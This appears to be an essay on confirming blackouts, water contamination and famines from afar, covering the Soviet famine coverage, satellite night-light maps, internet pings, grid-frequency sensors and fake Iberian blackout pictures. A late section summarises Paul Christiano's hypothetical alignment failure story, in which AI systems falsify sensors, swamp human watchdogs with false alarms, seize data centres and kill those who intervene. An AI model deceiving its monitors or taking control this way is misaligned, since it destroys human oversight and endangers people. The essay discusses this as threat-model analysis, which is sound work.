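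Electricity traders in the European Union can check reports of outages against a better source than social media. They would seem an obvious target for false reports, since the loss of a large power station can raise wholesale prices sharply. But a law known as REMIT obliges companies to publish promptly any information about their power stations, gas stores and other facilities that would be likely to move wholesale prices, including breakdowns. It also forbids them to trade on the information first, and makes spreading false information about supply an offence. Under a separate regulation of 2013, a change of 100 megawatts or more in a generating unit's available output must appear on a public website within an hour. A trader who sees a picture of a burning power station can therefore look up what its owner has disclosed, and if nothing has appeared after an hour, the picture is probably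 false.

These rules are meant for people who buy electricity in bulk, and they help little with a local blackout. An average European household uses about 0.4 kilowatts, so a town of 20,000 homes uses about 8 megawatts. If the town's substation fails, the wholesale price barely changes, so traders don't need to know about it.

The disclosures also come from the plant's owner, so they have the same weakness as a utility's own outage map. In 2020 the British energy regulator announced that the generating company InterGen would pay £37 million over false signals it had sent to National Grid in 2016. The company had indicated that its power stations would not run during the evening peak, and National Grid then paid it to run them. British electricity customers ultimately bore the cost. Like Argentina's bondholders, customers of a dishonest supplier cannot simply trade on the true information.

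### Neighbours who could send help

A neighbouring region with repair crews to spare normally sends them in response to a direct request, not to posts. American utilities have standing agreements under which a company that has lost part of its network asks others for crews and pays their costs. The request comes from a known colleague, so a stranger would find it hard to forge. Power companies that share a line also notice a failure directly, because the flow between them changes or stops. Operators in France and Morocco knew about the Iberian blackout as it happened, and supplied electricity to help restart the Spanish grid.

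An arrangement that depends on a request fails if no one makes the request. After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico's state-owned utility did not call on the mainland companies for about six weeks, although everyone in the industry knew that the island had lost power. Instead, it signed a contract worth up to $300 million with Whitefish Energy, a Montana firm that had two full-time employees when the storm hit. At the end of October, after an outcry, the governor asked for the contract to be cancelled and requested crews from New York and Florida.

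National governments also hold back requests, sometimes to protect their reputation. In the draft paper *No relief*, Grossman (2024) argues that leaders consider how an appeal for humanitarian aid would affect powerful donors' view of their competence. In Grossman's account, asking for help in a slow disaster such as a drought makes a government look incompetent because it had time to act. If this is right, a food shortage is easy to overlook from abroad, since foreign television rarely covers it and the government has a reason not to mention it.

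Noise could also discourage neighbours from helping, because a region that fears an outage of its own will keep its crews, fuel and grain at home. If false forecasts like the one in Metro Cebu were aimed at the neighbours instead of the people in the outage, they might delay help without disputing any true report. No known case has worked this way, but it would only require slightly increasing a worry that neighbours ordinarily have.

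### Foreign reporting of the Soviet famine, 1932–33

In 1921 the Soviet government admitted that it had a famine and let foreigners help. The American Relief Administration fed more than ten million people a day at the height of its work. In the winter of 1932–33, after the state had forced peasants onto collective farms and taken too much of their grain, it denied that there was a famine. Historians commonly estimate that between five and nine million people died, several million of them in Ukraine. The government restricted peasants' travel in January 1933. It soon kept foreign correspondents out of the worst regions, and it censored what they sent from Moscow.

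Gareth Jones, a Welsh journalist who had advised the former prime minister David Lloyd George, evaded the ban in March 1933. He bought a train ticket for Kharkiv, then the capital of Soviet Ukraine, got off early and walked between villages for several days, sleeping in peasants' homes. Once he was safely in Berlin, on 29 March, he told reporters that people everywhere had said they had no bread and were dying. American and British newspapers printed his account. Malcolm Muggeridge, a British journalist in Moscow, had sent similar reports out in the diplomatic bag, and the Manchester Guardian had published them a few days earlier without his name.

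Walter Duranty, the Moscow correspondent of the New York Times, contradicted Jones on 31 March. Duranty had won a Pulitzer Prize the year before and was probably the best-known foreign reporter in the country. He wrote that there was "no actual starvation", although he conceded that many people were dying of diseases caused by malnutrition. He called Jones's judgement hasty because it was based on a walk of about 40 miles near one city, whereas Duranty had consulted Soviet officials and foreign embassies.

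The objection to the sample was fair in principle. Neighbouring villages tend to have the same harvest, so reports from a dozen of them are not independent evidence about Ukraine. But in a letter that the New York Times printed in May, Jones replied that besides making the walk, he had spoken to 20 to 30 consuls and diplomats, whose information agreed with his, and had seen letters from starving German settlers. He wrote that the journalists could not say so because the censors had made them experts in euphemism. Duranty's extra sources were either officials with a reason to lie or diplomats who were not free to speak publicly.

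Duranty seems to have known better, at least later. In September 1933, after travelling in the south, he told British diplomats in Moscow that as many as ten million people might have died directly or indirectly from lack of food. Eugene Lyons, an American correspondent in Moscow, wrote in his 1937 memoir that he and his colleagues had met the Soviet press censor and agreed to discredit Jones, because they needed the censor's cooperation to cover the coming trial of some British engineers. Historians disagree about whether the meeting happened as he described it.

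This was concealment by noise on a very small scale. Censorship had left only a handful of true reports, so a single contradiction from a trusted journalist was enough to make a reader in New York unsure. Duranty could create that doubt without producing more reports than Jones, or even denying that people were dying.

Foreign governments knew more about the famine than their newspapers' readers did. Italian and German consuls in Ukraine described the starvation in detail, and British diplomats reported it too. In 1934 a Foreign Office official noted privately that the British government had information about the famine but did not want to publish it because Soviet leaders would resent that. The United States opened diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union in November 1933.

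Even if people had believed Jones, that alone would not have fed anybody. Deaths in Ukraine peaked in June, more than two months after his press conference, so there was time for help to arrive, but no relief agency could enter without Soviet permission. When the archbishop of Vienna appealed for international aid that August, Soviet officials again denied the famine. Foreigners had some influence, because the Soviet Union exported about 1.7 million tonnes of grain in each of those two years and needed the money. In April 1933 Britain banned most imports from the Soviet Union over the arrest of six British engineers, and it lifted the ban in July.

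## Checking an outage from a distance with instruments

In 1933, an editor in New York who doubted Jones's account of the famine could check it only against what other people said. Today, someone who doubts a report of a blackout can also check measurements that don't depend on witnesses or the utility. Satellites record how much light a town gives off at night. Computers abroad can test whether its home routers respond, and a sensor plugged into a wall socket hundreds of kilometres away detects a large power station disconnecting from the grid. Each method misses some kinds of outage, and none measures water or food supplies.

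### Light at night

Three American satellites, Suomi-NPP, NOAA-20 and NOAA-21, carry a sensor sensitive enough to record street lighting. NASA's Black Marble system turns its readings into daily maps with pixels about 500 metres across, after correcting for moonlight, haze and other effects that have nothing to do with lamps. To find an outage, an analyst compares one night with a baseline:

percentage of normal = 100 × radiance tonight / usual radiance

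*Multimodal Power Outage Prediction for Rapid Disaster Response and Resource Allocation* (2024) uses the average of the last three monthly maps as the usual radiance. A district that normally gives off 40 units of light but gives off 10 tonight is at 25 per cent of its usual radiance.

Román, Stokes and colleagues (2019), in *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, applied the method to the island for six months. Total light fell by 80 per cent immediately after the storm. Its recovery followed the utility's own figures fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.839 and an average difference of about 18 per cent. They also converted dimness into lost days:

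days without electricity = Σ (1 − Lᵢ/L₀) × Dᵢ

Here L₀ is the radiance before the storm, Lᵢ is the radiance in stage i of the recovery, and Dᵢ is the length of that stage in days. A town that spent 60 days at 20 per cent of its normal light and another 60 days at 70 per cent would have lost 48 + 18 = 66 days. By this measure, rural municipalities lost 131 days on average and urban ones 115. The utility's public reports gave only a weekly figure for the whole island, so they could not have shown this difference.

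Much of the light on the maps comes from street lamps, which crews often repair after hospitals and businesses have power again, so the maps can understate a recovery. The maps also cannot distinguish a house on a generator from one on the grid. Román and colleagues combined images over four days to reduce errors from cloud, which is acceptable for a months-long blackout but useless for one that lasts an afternoon.

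The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 in the afternoon. The earliest frame in the animation accompanying Sky at Night Magazine's *Spain and Portugal blackout from space* (2025) is from 03:12 the next morning, nearly 15 hours later. Portugal had power again by then. *Blackout in Andalusia* (Hansen, 2025) reports that lights had returned to most cities on the peninsula, but rural areas, especially in Andalusia, were still dark. ESA's *Back to light* (2025) reports that the recovery was nearly complete by about five in the morning. CIMSS's *Power outage on the Iberian Peninsula in the Day Night Band* (2025) found no widespread outage in the following night's images.

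The satellites recorded only the last hours of one of Europe's largest blackouts. ESA describes the night as mostly cloudless, but CIRA's *Power Outages in Spain and Portugal* (2025) warns that cloud caused some of the apparent dimming in northern Spain. Under heavy cloud, a distant official relying on these images might have learned nothing about the outage.

### Home connections that stop responding

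Internet probing is much quicker. APNIC's *IODA* (2024) describes a system at the Georgia Institute of Technology that sends short test messages, or pings, to addresses around the world every ten minutes. The system records which blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses reply and adds up the results by country, province and network.

Madory (2025), in *Lunes Sin Luz*, shows that successful pings into Spain fell steeply shortly after 12:30 local time on the day of the Iberian blackout. The number of published routes, which tell networks how to reach one another, hardly changed. Aben and de Kock (2025), in *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage*, likewise found no significant change in the routing connections they monitor, including those in Spain and Portugal. Someone who checked only the routes would have missed the blackout, because the equipment that publishes them mostly had backup power.

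*Scanning the Spanish grid outage* (2025), by Driftnet, a company that continuously scans the internet, found that the number of responding addresses in Spain and Portugal fell by almost half. A larger share of home routers than of remotely operated servers disappeared, and some hosting companies showed no effect. But the number of active machines in Madrid and Lisbon seemed almost constant. Driftnet suspects that this is partly because address databases often list a company's machines at its headquarters, even when they are elsewhere. It can therefore be hard to tell where a blackout occurred within a country, even when the national total clearly shows it.

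A failed ping does not reveal whether the power or only the internet connection has failed. Bayat, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Down for Failure*, designed a way to separate the two using American home connections:

1. Give each address a score for how reliably it replies. After each ping, the new score is 0.99 times the old one, plus 0.01 if the address replied.
2. Every two to ten minutes, ping a random sample from each county that favours high scores, and compare the replies with the number the scores predict. If 200 addresses have an average score of 0.9, about 180 should reply.
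3. If far fewer reply, look at each internet provider separately. A fault at one provider affects only its own customers, while a power cut should affect every provider's customers at once.

During Hurricane Florence in September 2018, the method agreed with utility reports in North and South Carolina about 90 per cent of the time. That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it was, because it includes counties that both sources correctly recorded as having power and counts an outage as a match if the two sources detected it within six hours of each other. However, some of the disagreements may have been the utilities' mistakes. In Columbus County, utility data still showed an outage after most of the sampled homes had started replying again.

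The method works only where enough homes reply. Bayat and colleagues left out counties where they expected fewer than ten replies, so the most thinly populated places had no coverage. In *Durbin*, Enayet and Heidemann (2024) point out that pings cannot reach machines behind firewalls and that existing probing systems do not cover IPv6, the newer form of internet address. Most phones do not answer pings either. When Pakistan's government shut down mobile networks on election day in February 2024, the Georgia Tech system did not automatically flag the outage.

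Small outages can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults. ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California, estimated that about 0.3 per cent of the internet is unreachable at any time. At that rate, routine faults would have made about 12,000 of the roughly 4.1 million address blocks it probed in 2016 unreachable at any moment.

Governments can also cut off a region's addresses while its power is on. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) acknowledges that its probes could not distinguish deliberate blocking from firewalls that simply don't reply. Night lights can help distinguish a shutdown from a power cut. If the addresses don't respond but the streets are lit, the likely cause is a shutdown or a broken cable. If the streets are dark too, it is probably a power cut.

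Amateur radio signals provide another clue, because operators need electricity to transmit but not necessarily an internet connection. In *When the Lights Went Out*, Hohlfeld used a public log of radio signals from Spain and Portugal and found that some operators were back on the air before network measurements showed a broader recovery.

### The frequency of the grid

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly because they have to carry its load. If a city is cut off from the grid, the generators speed up. Either change alters the frequency at every socket on the grid within seconds.

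The University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory run a network called FNET/GridEye that uses this effect. Its sensors plug into ordinary outlets, as *Image Embedding of PMU Data for Deep Learning towards Transient Disturbance Classification* (2018) describes. The sensors take ten readings a second, stamp each with satellite time and send it over the internet, according to *Frequency Observations and Statistic Analysis of Worldwide Main Power Grids Using FNET/GridEye* (2019).

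How fast the frequency moves depends on the grid's inertia, the energy stored in its spinning machines:

rate of change ≈ f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power as a share of the grid's rated capacity, and H is the inertia in seconds. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives an H of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for the Iberian system at the time of the blackout. With H at 2.4, if an isolated Iberian grid lost a tenth of its capacity, its frequency would fall by 50 × 0.1/4.8, or about one hertz per second.

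A presentation by EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, combines FNET/GridEye readings with the timeline from Europe's grid operators to follow the collapse to the second. The frequency had fallen to 48 hertz by 12:33:21, when the main lines between Spain and France disconnected. *Rethinking the green power grid* notes that the abnormal voltages stayed largely within Iberia, but the frequency disturbance spread across the whole continental grid. The think tank Agora Energiewende reproduces traces from Málaga, Porto and Freiburg in southern Germany that show swings about 15 minutes before the collapse. Someone with a sensor in Freiburg could have known that something was badly wrong with the grid without reading any posts about it.

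That person could not have learned whether a particular town had power. On 6 August 2018, an American power station failed while supplying 690 megawatts. *Calculate Center-of-Inertia Frequency and System RoCoF Using PMU Data* (2020) reports that the frequency near the site fell by 0.04 hertz, to about 59.96. A town of 20,000 homes uses about 8 megawatts, so losing it would, in proportion, move the frequency by 0.04 × 8/690, or about 0.0005 hertz. *Distributed Frequency Emergency Control with Coordinated Edge Intelligence* (2020) gives 0.01 hertz, 20 times as much, as an example of noise at a socket that could cause a false alarm. Its design accepts an event as real only after five falling readings in a row.

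Frequency measurements also show when a grid broke up, but not when the power came back. Once the lines between Spain and France had disconnected, measurements from a socket in Freiburg contained no information about the Spanish grid. Sensors in the blackout area would have lost power or their internet connection unless they had a backup.

The size of an event is harder to measure independently than its timing. FNET/GridEye estimates size and location, but *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026), a study of the grid in eastern North America, uses the network only for frequency. Its figures for megawatts lost come from the records of NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid.

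| | Night lights | Internet probing | Grid frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | About 500 metres | 256 addresses, usually grouped by county or province | A whole grid, with an estimated location |
| Delay | Until the next clear night | About 10 minutes | Seconds |
| Measured outage | Puerto Rico, 2017: light down 80% | Iberia, 2025: almost 50% fewer addresses | Iberia, 2025: down to 48 hertz |
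| What defeats it | Cloud, daylight, generators | Backup power, firewalls, few homes online, deliberate shutdowns | Outages the size of a town |

### Why water and food are harder

Satellites cannot detect a dry tap directly. Analysts can measure the surface of a reservoir from space and infer from dark streets that electric pumps have probably stopped. Detailed commercial images may show queues at water tankers. These methods do not reveal a burst main under a lit street. They also would not have revealed the lead in Flint's water, since the river was full and the pumps worked, and detecting lead requires someone to take a sample from a tap.

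Food leaves more evidence. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so analysts calculate a vegetation index from satellite images:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red)/(near-infrared + red)

A field that reflects 50 per cent of near-infrared light and 10 per cent of red scores 0.67, and one that reflects 30 and 20 per cent scores 0.2. Comparing a region's score with its scores from the same weeks in earlier years gives warning of a poor harvest, often before the crop is gathered.

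Such images would have been useful to the government in Beijing in 1958, when the provinces were exaggerating their harvests. But they would not have shown where the famine was, because death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per head. Crop images also reveal little about hunger in a city that buys its food from elsewhere, or in a besieged town surrounded by healthy fields.

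Market prices more closely reflect what people can eat. If the price of maize doubles in one district and holds steady in the next, food is probably not reaching the first. Price controls weaken the signal, because the official price stays the same while the shelves empty. Surveyors also have to visit shops or ring traders, so a price survey is a sample of reports that still depends on witnesses. A local authority can frighten the traders or keep the surveyors out.

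These systems also depend on continued funding. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the United States set up in 1985, combines crop images, rainfall and prices for many of the world's hungriest countries. It went offline for several months in 2025 after the American government froze foreign aid.

### Fake satellite pictures of Iberia

Within hours of the Iberian blackout, people were sharing pictures that seemed to show the peninsula dark from space. EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, from the alliance of European public broadcasters, describes three of them. One was a real photograph that astronauts took from the International Space Station in 2014. Somebody had darkened Spain with a filter, which left a perfectly sharp edge along the Portuguese border although lights were visible on both sides. An Argentine news outlet used this picture in its coverage. Another picture, probably AI-generated,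 showed France in darkness too.

The third picture showed all of Spain and Portugal dark, along with the Balearic Islands, which had not lost power. The fact-checking team at RTVE, Spain's public broadcaster, exposed it as fake. Nobody could have taken such a picture before night fell at 9:32 p.m., and by then about 35 per cent of the power supply in the city of A Coruña had returned. Lights should have been visible there, but the picture showed none.

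The share restored normally comes from the electricity industry, so the check probably relied on the industry's honesty. Checking the pictures against the time of nightfall did not require that trust. Maldita.es' *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world* reports that people posted some of the night pictures while it was still daylight in Spain, which was enough to show that those pictures could not be of the blackout. The Spanish fact-checkers also found that the Pravda network, a group of sites that spreads Russian propaganda, had published one of the pictures, and that none of the widely shared ones named a source.

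These pictures exaggerated a real event. Tens of millions of people had experienced the blackout, so nobody could have used the fakes to deny it. An outage in a single town would be easier to deny. If the most widely shared picture of it were a forgery, an official who wanted to do nothing could use the forgery to dismiss the real outage as fake, and so benefit from the liar's dividend.

Anyone who doubts a satellite picture on social media can look up the Black Marble readings that NASA publishes, because altering a copy of the picture does not change the archive. Forging the readings would require breaking into NASA's systems or lighting the streets of a dark town with generators. Whoever controls a region's internet connection could set a machine elsewhere to answer pings for homes that have no power. Falsifying grid frequency readings would be harder to get away with, because anyone on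 the same grid can plug in another sensor and should get almost the same reading.

A large outage is hard to hide from several instruments unless someone controls them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three instruments wrongly reads "normal" in 5 per cent of the large outages it should detect. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss the same outage is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that one attacker controls all three, the probability that they all read "normal" rises to just over 1 per cent, about 80 times as high. Adding a fourth instrument would hardly help if the attacker controlled that one too.

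### Christiano's story of total deception

"Outer alignment" is the problem of giving an AI system the right goal. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems control all the instruments. Companies and governments can no longer understand what their AI systems do, so they train the systems to produce results that look good on every available measurement.

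An early failure closely resembles a concealed outage. In a war game, automated drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications and make everything there look fine. The people in charge respond by also checking satellites and other indicators, which works. They then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that a hundred others would record an attack on any one of them.

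Over time, machines come to build and run most of the sensors and the networks that carry their data. People still train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but false alarms become so common that people can no longer tell which alarms are real, and they stop reacting. Eventually the AI systems insert flaws into the sensors, destroy some of them, seize the data centres and replace the training data with images of permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

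Satellite images and pings would be no protection if an AI system falsified them, but that would take far more than noise. The false alarms make people less vigilant without corrupting any cameras. To hide one blackout this way today, an AI system would have to alter images from satellites owned by different governments and companies, answer pings sent from many countries, and falsify the readings of any sensor that somebody might plug in. It would also have to stop residents from driving out and relatives from driving in. Even then, the people without electricity would know about the blackout. In the story, they do not have to be deceived, because by the end they are dead or powerless.

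Christiano wrote the scenario to explore one way things could go wrong, not as a forecast. He says that in it alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, perhaps at the "10-20th percentile" on each. He also says some other researchers would find this particular failure extremely implausible. He is a bit sceptical that society would be so well organised, and thinks things would probably become a mess much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud and theft.

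The story therefore gives little reason to distrust satellites and pings now, though it does give a reason to keep some instruments that no AI system builds, runs or reports on. Its variations are more troubling for anyone who relies on detection. In one, the AI system only has to prevent people from fixing the outage and does not need to corrupt the sensors, so everyone could know about the outage and still be unable to end it.

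## When the delay is long enough to do harm

Confirming a blackout from a distance helps the people in it only if there is still time to reach them. That depends on three durations. Verification time, V, runs from the start of an outage until a distant audience is sure enough of it to act. Relief time, R, is how long help then takes to arrive. Harm time, H, runs from the start of the outage until its effects become grave or irreversible. The geographic gap matters when

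V + R > H

Noise is responsible only for the part of V that it adds. If officials would need V₀ hours without noise, and noise adds n hours, it changes the outcome for a particular person when

V₀ + R ≤ H < V₀ + n + R

Suppose a household has enough water for 72 hours, a tanker takes 24 hours to arrive, and officials normally need six hours to verify the outage. That leaves 42 hours to spare. Noise that delays verification by ten hours does no harm, but a 50-hour delay would leave the household without water for eight hours. If the tanker took 80 hours to arrive, the household would run out of water even without any noise.

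People in the same outage have different harm times. If F(t) is the share of people whose harm time is t or less, noise in an outage that affects N people harms a further

N × [F(V₀ + n + R) − F(V₀ + R)]

of them. A few hours' delay can therefore do great damage if many people run out of something at about the same time.

### How soon an outage becomes dangerous

People who use electrical medical equipment at home are among those an outage harms soonest. A mains-powered oxygen concentrator usually stops as soon as the power fails, and its user then depends on any cylinders in the house. FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025), the American federal plan for long blackouts, expects people who rely on such equipment to overwhelm hospitals if the power is off for more than a few days. Some of them cannot leave home without help. Dialysis centres generally have no generators, though they may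 be able to send patients to another centre that has power.

Hospitals have generators, but the amount of fuel they hold varies widely. According to Los Angeles County's *Healthcare Facility Emergency Power Resilience Playbook*, 78 hospitals could run for about 100 hours on average with full tanks, close to the 96 hours that the federal government considers ideal. But 14 of them had less than 40 hours of fuel, including two with less than 20. *Emergency Generator*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, explains that a hospital must plan for 96 hours without outside support but need not store that much fuel. The hospital can instead plan to use less power or arrange deliveries.

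A generator can also break down before its fuel runs out. FEMA puts the failure rate of backup generators at about 15 per cent after 24 hours of continuous use. If failures were independent, a hospital with three generators would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of losing them all (0.15³), compared with 15 per cent for a hospital with one. Failures aren't always independent, because generators may share a tank, and old diesel forms sediment that can affect them all.

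Official sources give different estimates of how long a hospital can manage without water services. An early draft of the *Disaster Resilience Framework* from NIST, the American standards agency, says hospitals generally have enough supplies and storage for three or four days without water or wastewater services. The *Water Sector Resilience Final Report and Recommendations* from NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, warns that losing wastewater discharge could degrade nearly all hospital functions within two hours. Both could be right, since a degraded hospital may still treat patients, but a hospital with 100 hours of diesel could be in trouble long before its fuel runs out.

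The public water supply also depends on electric pumps. In *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, a study for the German parliament, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) judged that much of the country's stored water and emergency power could cover disruptions of less than a few hours. They expected food shops to empty within a few days, since most warehouses could not keep their stock frozen for more than two days. They expected medical care to be significantly impaired after 24 hours and to largely break down within a week without outside help. These are expert judgements about a blackout across several German states, which has never happened.

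Water supplies failed more gradually in Texas in February 2021, when extreme cold caused widespread power cuts. On Monday, some places told residents not to drink tap water. By noon on Wednesday, 332 water systems had reported problems and about 7 million people needed to boil their water, according to the public broadcaster WGCU (2021). By Friday, over 1,180 systems had reported problems, and the disruption affected 14.6 million people (The Texas Tribune, *Texans now face a water crisis after enduring days without power*, 2021). Burst pipes and failed pumps both contributed. An official who had verified the blackout on Monday could have foreseen the water shortage without waiting for reports of it.

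The cold killed more people than the lack of water. About 12 million Texans lost power over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the state's final count was 246 deaths, 161 of them from hypothermia. Most of those 161 people were 60 or older. Another 25 people died because an existing illness got worse, for example after they lost dialysis or oxygen, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Texas DSHS (2021), the state health department, counted a death only if a medical certifier had verified its connection with the storm, so the true toll is probably higher. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate of four or five times the count at the time, which was 151. That would be roughly 600 to 750 deaths.

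Very little of this was due to slow verification. The whole state knew about the blackout, and Toby Baker, who ran its environmental regulator, wrote in *Winter storm exposed state's vulnerable water infrastructure* (Baker, 2021) that his family had no water for four and a half days. Officials knew the grid was failing, but they still didn't know which unheated flats had an 80-year-old living alone. Care homes had staff on hand, but losing power or water was associated with higher mortality there too. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares the 231 Texas homes that lost either with the rest of a sample of 1,174 and puts the difference in mortality rate at about 0.13 percentage points.

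Heat can kill almost as quickly as cold. In September 2017, Hurricane Irma cut the power to the air conditioning of a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida. Residents began dying within three days, and the authorities eventually attributed 12 deaths to the heat. The home was next to a hospital that had power. The home's staff had reported the fault to the electricity company and the state, but the people who could have helped did not recognise how urgent it was.

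A blackout of less than a day can be deadly, even in mild weather. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared deaths in Spain and Portugal with the number expected from earlier years. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase on the day itself or in Portugal. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, with an interval that included zero. In the newer study, the increase was no longer clear over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people had died only a few days early. Most homes had power again before a convoy from another country could have reached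 them, so slower verification abroad would hardly have changed the number of deaths.

### How soon help arrives

Official plans for delivering water differ by several days. The UK Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water* describes a duty on water companies in England to plan for an alternative supply within 24 hours. NIST's draft sets a goal of providing drinking water at community distribution points within three to seven days. It assumes that households have stored enough for three days, so even families who followed the storage advice could run out as the first points open.

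Repair crews from a neighbouring region can often arrive by road within a day or two of a request, but repairing a grid takes longer. FEMA says a large share of customers traditionally have power again in 72 to 96 hours, but warns planners not to expect this in a catastrophic outage. Utilities usually repair power stations and main lines first, and residential areas last. The federal government also has few generators of its own, as Puerto Rico found after Hurricane Maria.

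The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that American food aid had taken an average of 147 days to reach ten African countries, compared with 41 days for food that agencies bought within the region.

Subtracting relief time from harm time gives the latest moment at which officials can verify an outage and still help. In the following table, the 24-hour relief times for the oxygen user and the hospitals are assumptions, as is the oxygen user's six-hour supply.

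| Who is at risk | Harm time | Relief time | Time left for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen user with six hours of cylinders | 6 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Hospital with 30 hours of fuel | 30 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Hospital with 100 hours of fuel | 100 hours | 24 hours | 76 hours |
| Household with three days' water, English plan | 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Household with three days' water, NIST target | 72 hours | 72–168 hours | None |

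Only a neighbour or a local ambulance can reach the oxygen user in time, even if a distant ministry learns of the blackout immediately. Noise that confuses the ministry therefore makes no difference to her.

### A city-wide blackout

Suppose a city with 78 hospitals, as many as Los Angeles County has, loses all power for a week. The hospitals' tanks are full at the start, but local fuel stations cannot pump, so every hospital needs diesel from outside. Without noise, officials verify the blackout in one hour. A convoy takes 24 hours to reach all the hospitals.

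| Delay added by noise | Fuel arrives after | Hospitals already out of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 hours | 2 to 6 |
| 5 hours | 30 hours | 6 |
| 15 hours | 40 hours | 14 |
| 75 hours | 100 hours | 44 |

The first row is a range because the county groups the runtimes into bands. Fifteen hours of added delay would be disastrous, but fabricated posts could hardly cause it, because within minutes or hours the utility and the officials of neighbouring areas would report the same blackout and internet probes would detect it. Somebody would have to corrupt several of those sources at once to add 15 hours.

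Noise could do more damage after officials had accepted that the city had lost power, by misdirecting fuel deliveries. A forged request in the name of a hospital with 200 hours of diesel might send a tanker there before a hospital with 20 hours gets one. A dispatcher who already has a list of every hospital's fuel stock can avoid this by ignoring requests from strangers and sending the first tankers to the hospitals with the least fuel.

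### Contaminated water in a remote district

In a second hypothetical case, dangerous bacteria enter the water supply of a district of 5,000 people. Nobody can taste them, and they infect 100 people each day. The first patients fall ill on the third or fourth day. On the fifth, the clinic sends a water sample to a regional laboratory, which confirms the contamination a day later. A notice to boil water takes another half day to reach everyone. By then 650 people have been infected.

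Now suppose that fabricated reports of bad water have come from all over the region, and anxious officials have sent in samples from each place. The laboratory can test 20 samples a day and has 60 waiting, so the district's result arrives three days late. Another 300 people become infected, 100 for each day of delay. Unlike the hospitals, the district has no period in which officials can safely wait, because infections begin before anyone knows there is a problem.

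An outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000 suggests that these numbers are plausible. About 2,300 people in and around the town fell ill and seven died after bacteria from cattle manure entered a well. By 17 May, the manager of the local utility had received results showing that the water had failed tests, but he kept them to himself and assured health officials that the water was safe. The officials warned the public on 21 May. A public inquiry concluded that if he had disclosed the results, they would have issued the warning two days earlier, preventing 300 to 400 illnesses. If all 300 of the extra people infected in the hypothetical district fell ill, about one would die at Walkerton's ratio of deaths to illnesses.

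A false official assurance, not noise, caused the delay in Walkerton. Noise would have more time to conceal lead contamination, which causes no sudden outbreak. A three-day delay in discovering lead would add little to the harm, but residents of Flint drank the river water for almost 18 months.

### A food shortage that builds over months

In the third case, the harvest fails in a district of 200,000 people. Their food stocks keep deaths from rising until day 180. From then on, two people in every 10,000 die each day, the rate used to identify a famine. The normal rate is about 0.5, so this means 30 extra deaths a day. Without noise, donors are convinced by day 90 and send food, which ends the extra deaths as soon as it arrives. The relief times are the averages from the 2009 American report.

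| Delay added by noise | Regional food arrives | Extra deaths | American food arrives | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 131 | 0 | Day 237 | 1,710 |
| 30 days | Day 161 | 0 | Day 267 | 2,610 |
| 90 days | Day 221 | 1,230 | Day 327 | 4,410 |

A month of added doubt causes no extra deaths if donors buy food in the region, but it causes 900 if they ship it from the United States. These figures are simplified, because in real famines deaths rise gradually and food rarely reaches everyone at once.

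A month's delay is also more plausible here than a 15-hour delay is in the blackout, because a distant donor has to decide which of the conflicting prices, harvest estimates and stories to believe. A government that denies the shortage can dispute each survey as it appears, and could also cite fabricated pictures of full markets.

Donors can delay just as long without any noise. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network began warning of a crisis in Somalia in the second half of 2010, but the UN did not declare a famine until July 2011. A later study estimated that about 258,000 people died, roughly half of them before the declaration. The early warnings were accurate, but donors waited for something closer to certainty, and large sums arrived only after the declaration. Fighting and restrictions on aid also kept food out, so earlier decisions would not have saved everyone.

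### What widens the gap

The three cases differ mainly in how long doubt can last before somebody settles it. Six conditions make it last longer. Some have caused delays in real events, while the effect of others is inferred from related facts.

| Condition | Why verification takes longer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Few people affected | The outage may be too small for reporting rules and instruments | Inference |
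| Few ties to people elsewhere | Fewer officials hear from someone they know | Inference from friendship data |
| Lost communications | True reports cannot get out | Puerto Rico in 2017 |
| Slow or invisible onset | The people affected recognise the problem late | Flint and Walkerton |
| Officials inclined to disbelieve | They demand more proof | Flint and the Chinese famine |
| Several crises at once | Checks have to wait their turn | Partly inference |

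The inference about small outages is fairly safe, because a town can lose power without measurably changing the grid's frequency or reaching the American threshold of 50,000 customers. But nobody seems to have compared how long officials take to verify small and large outages. The argument about outside ties is weaker, since a small town may have a mayor who knows the minister, and one phone call can be enough.

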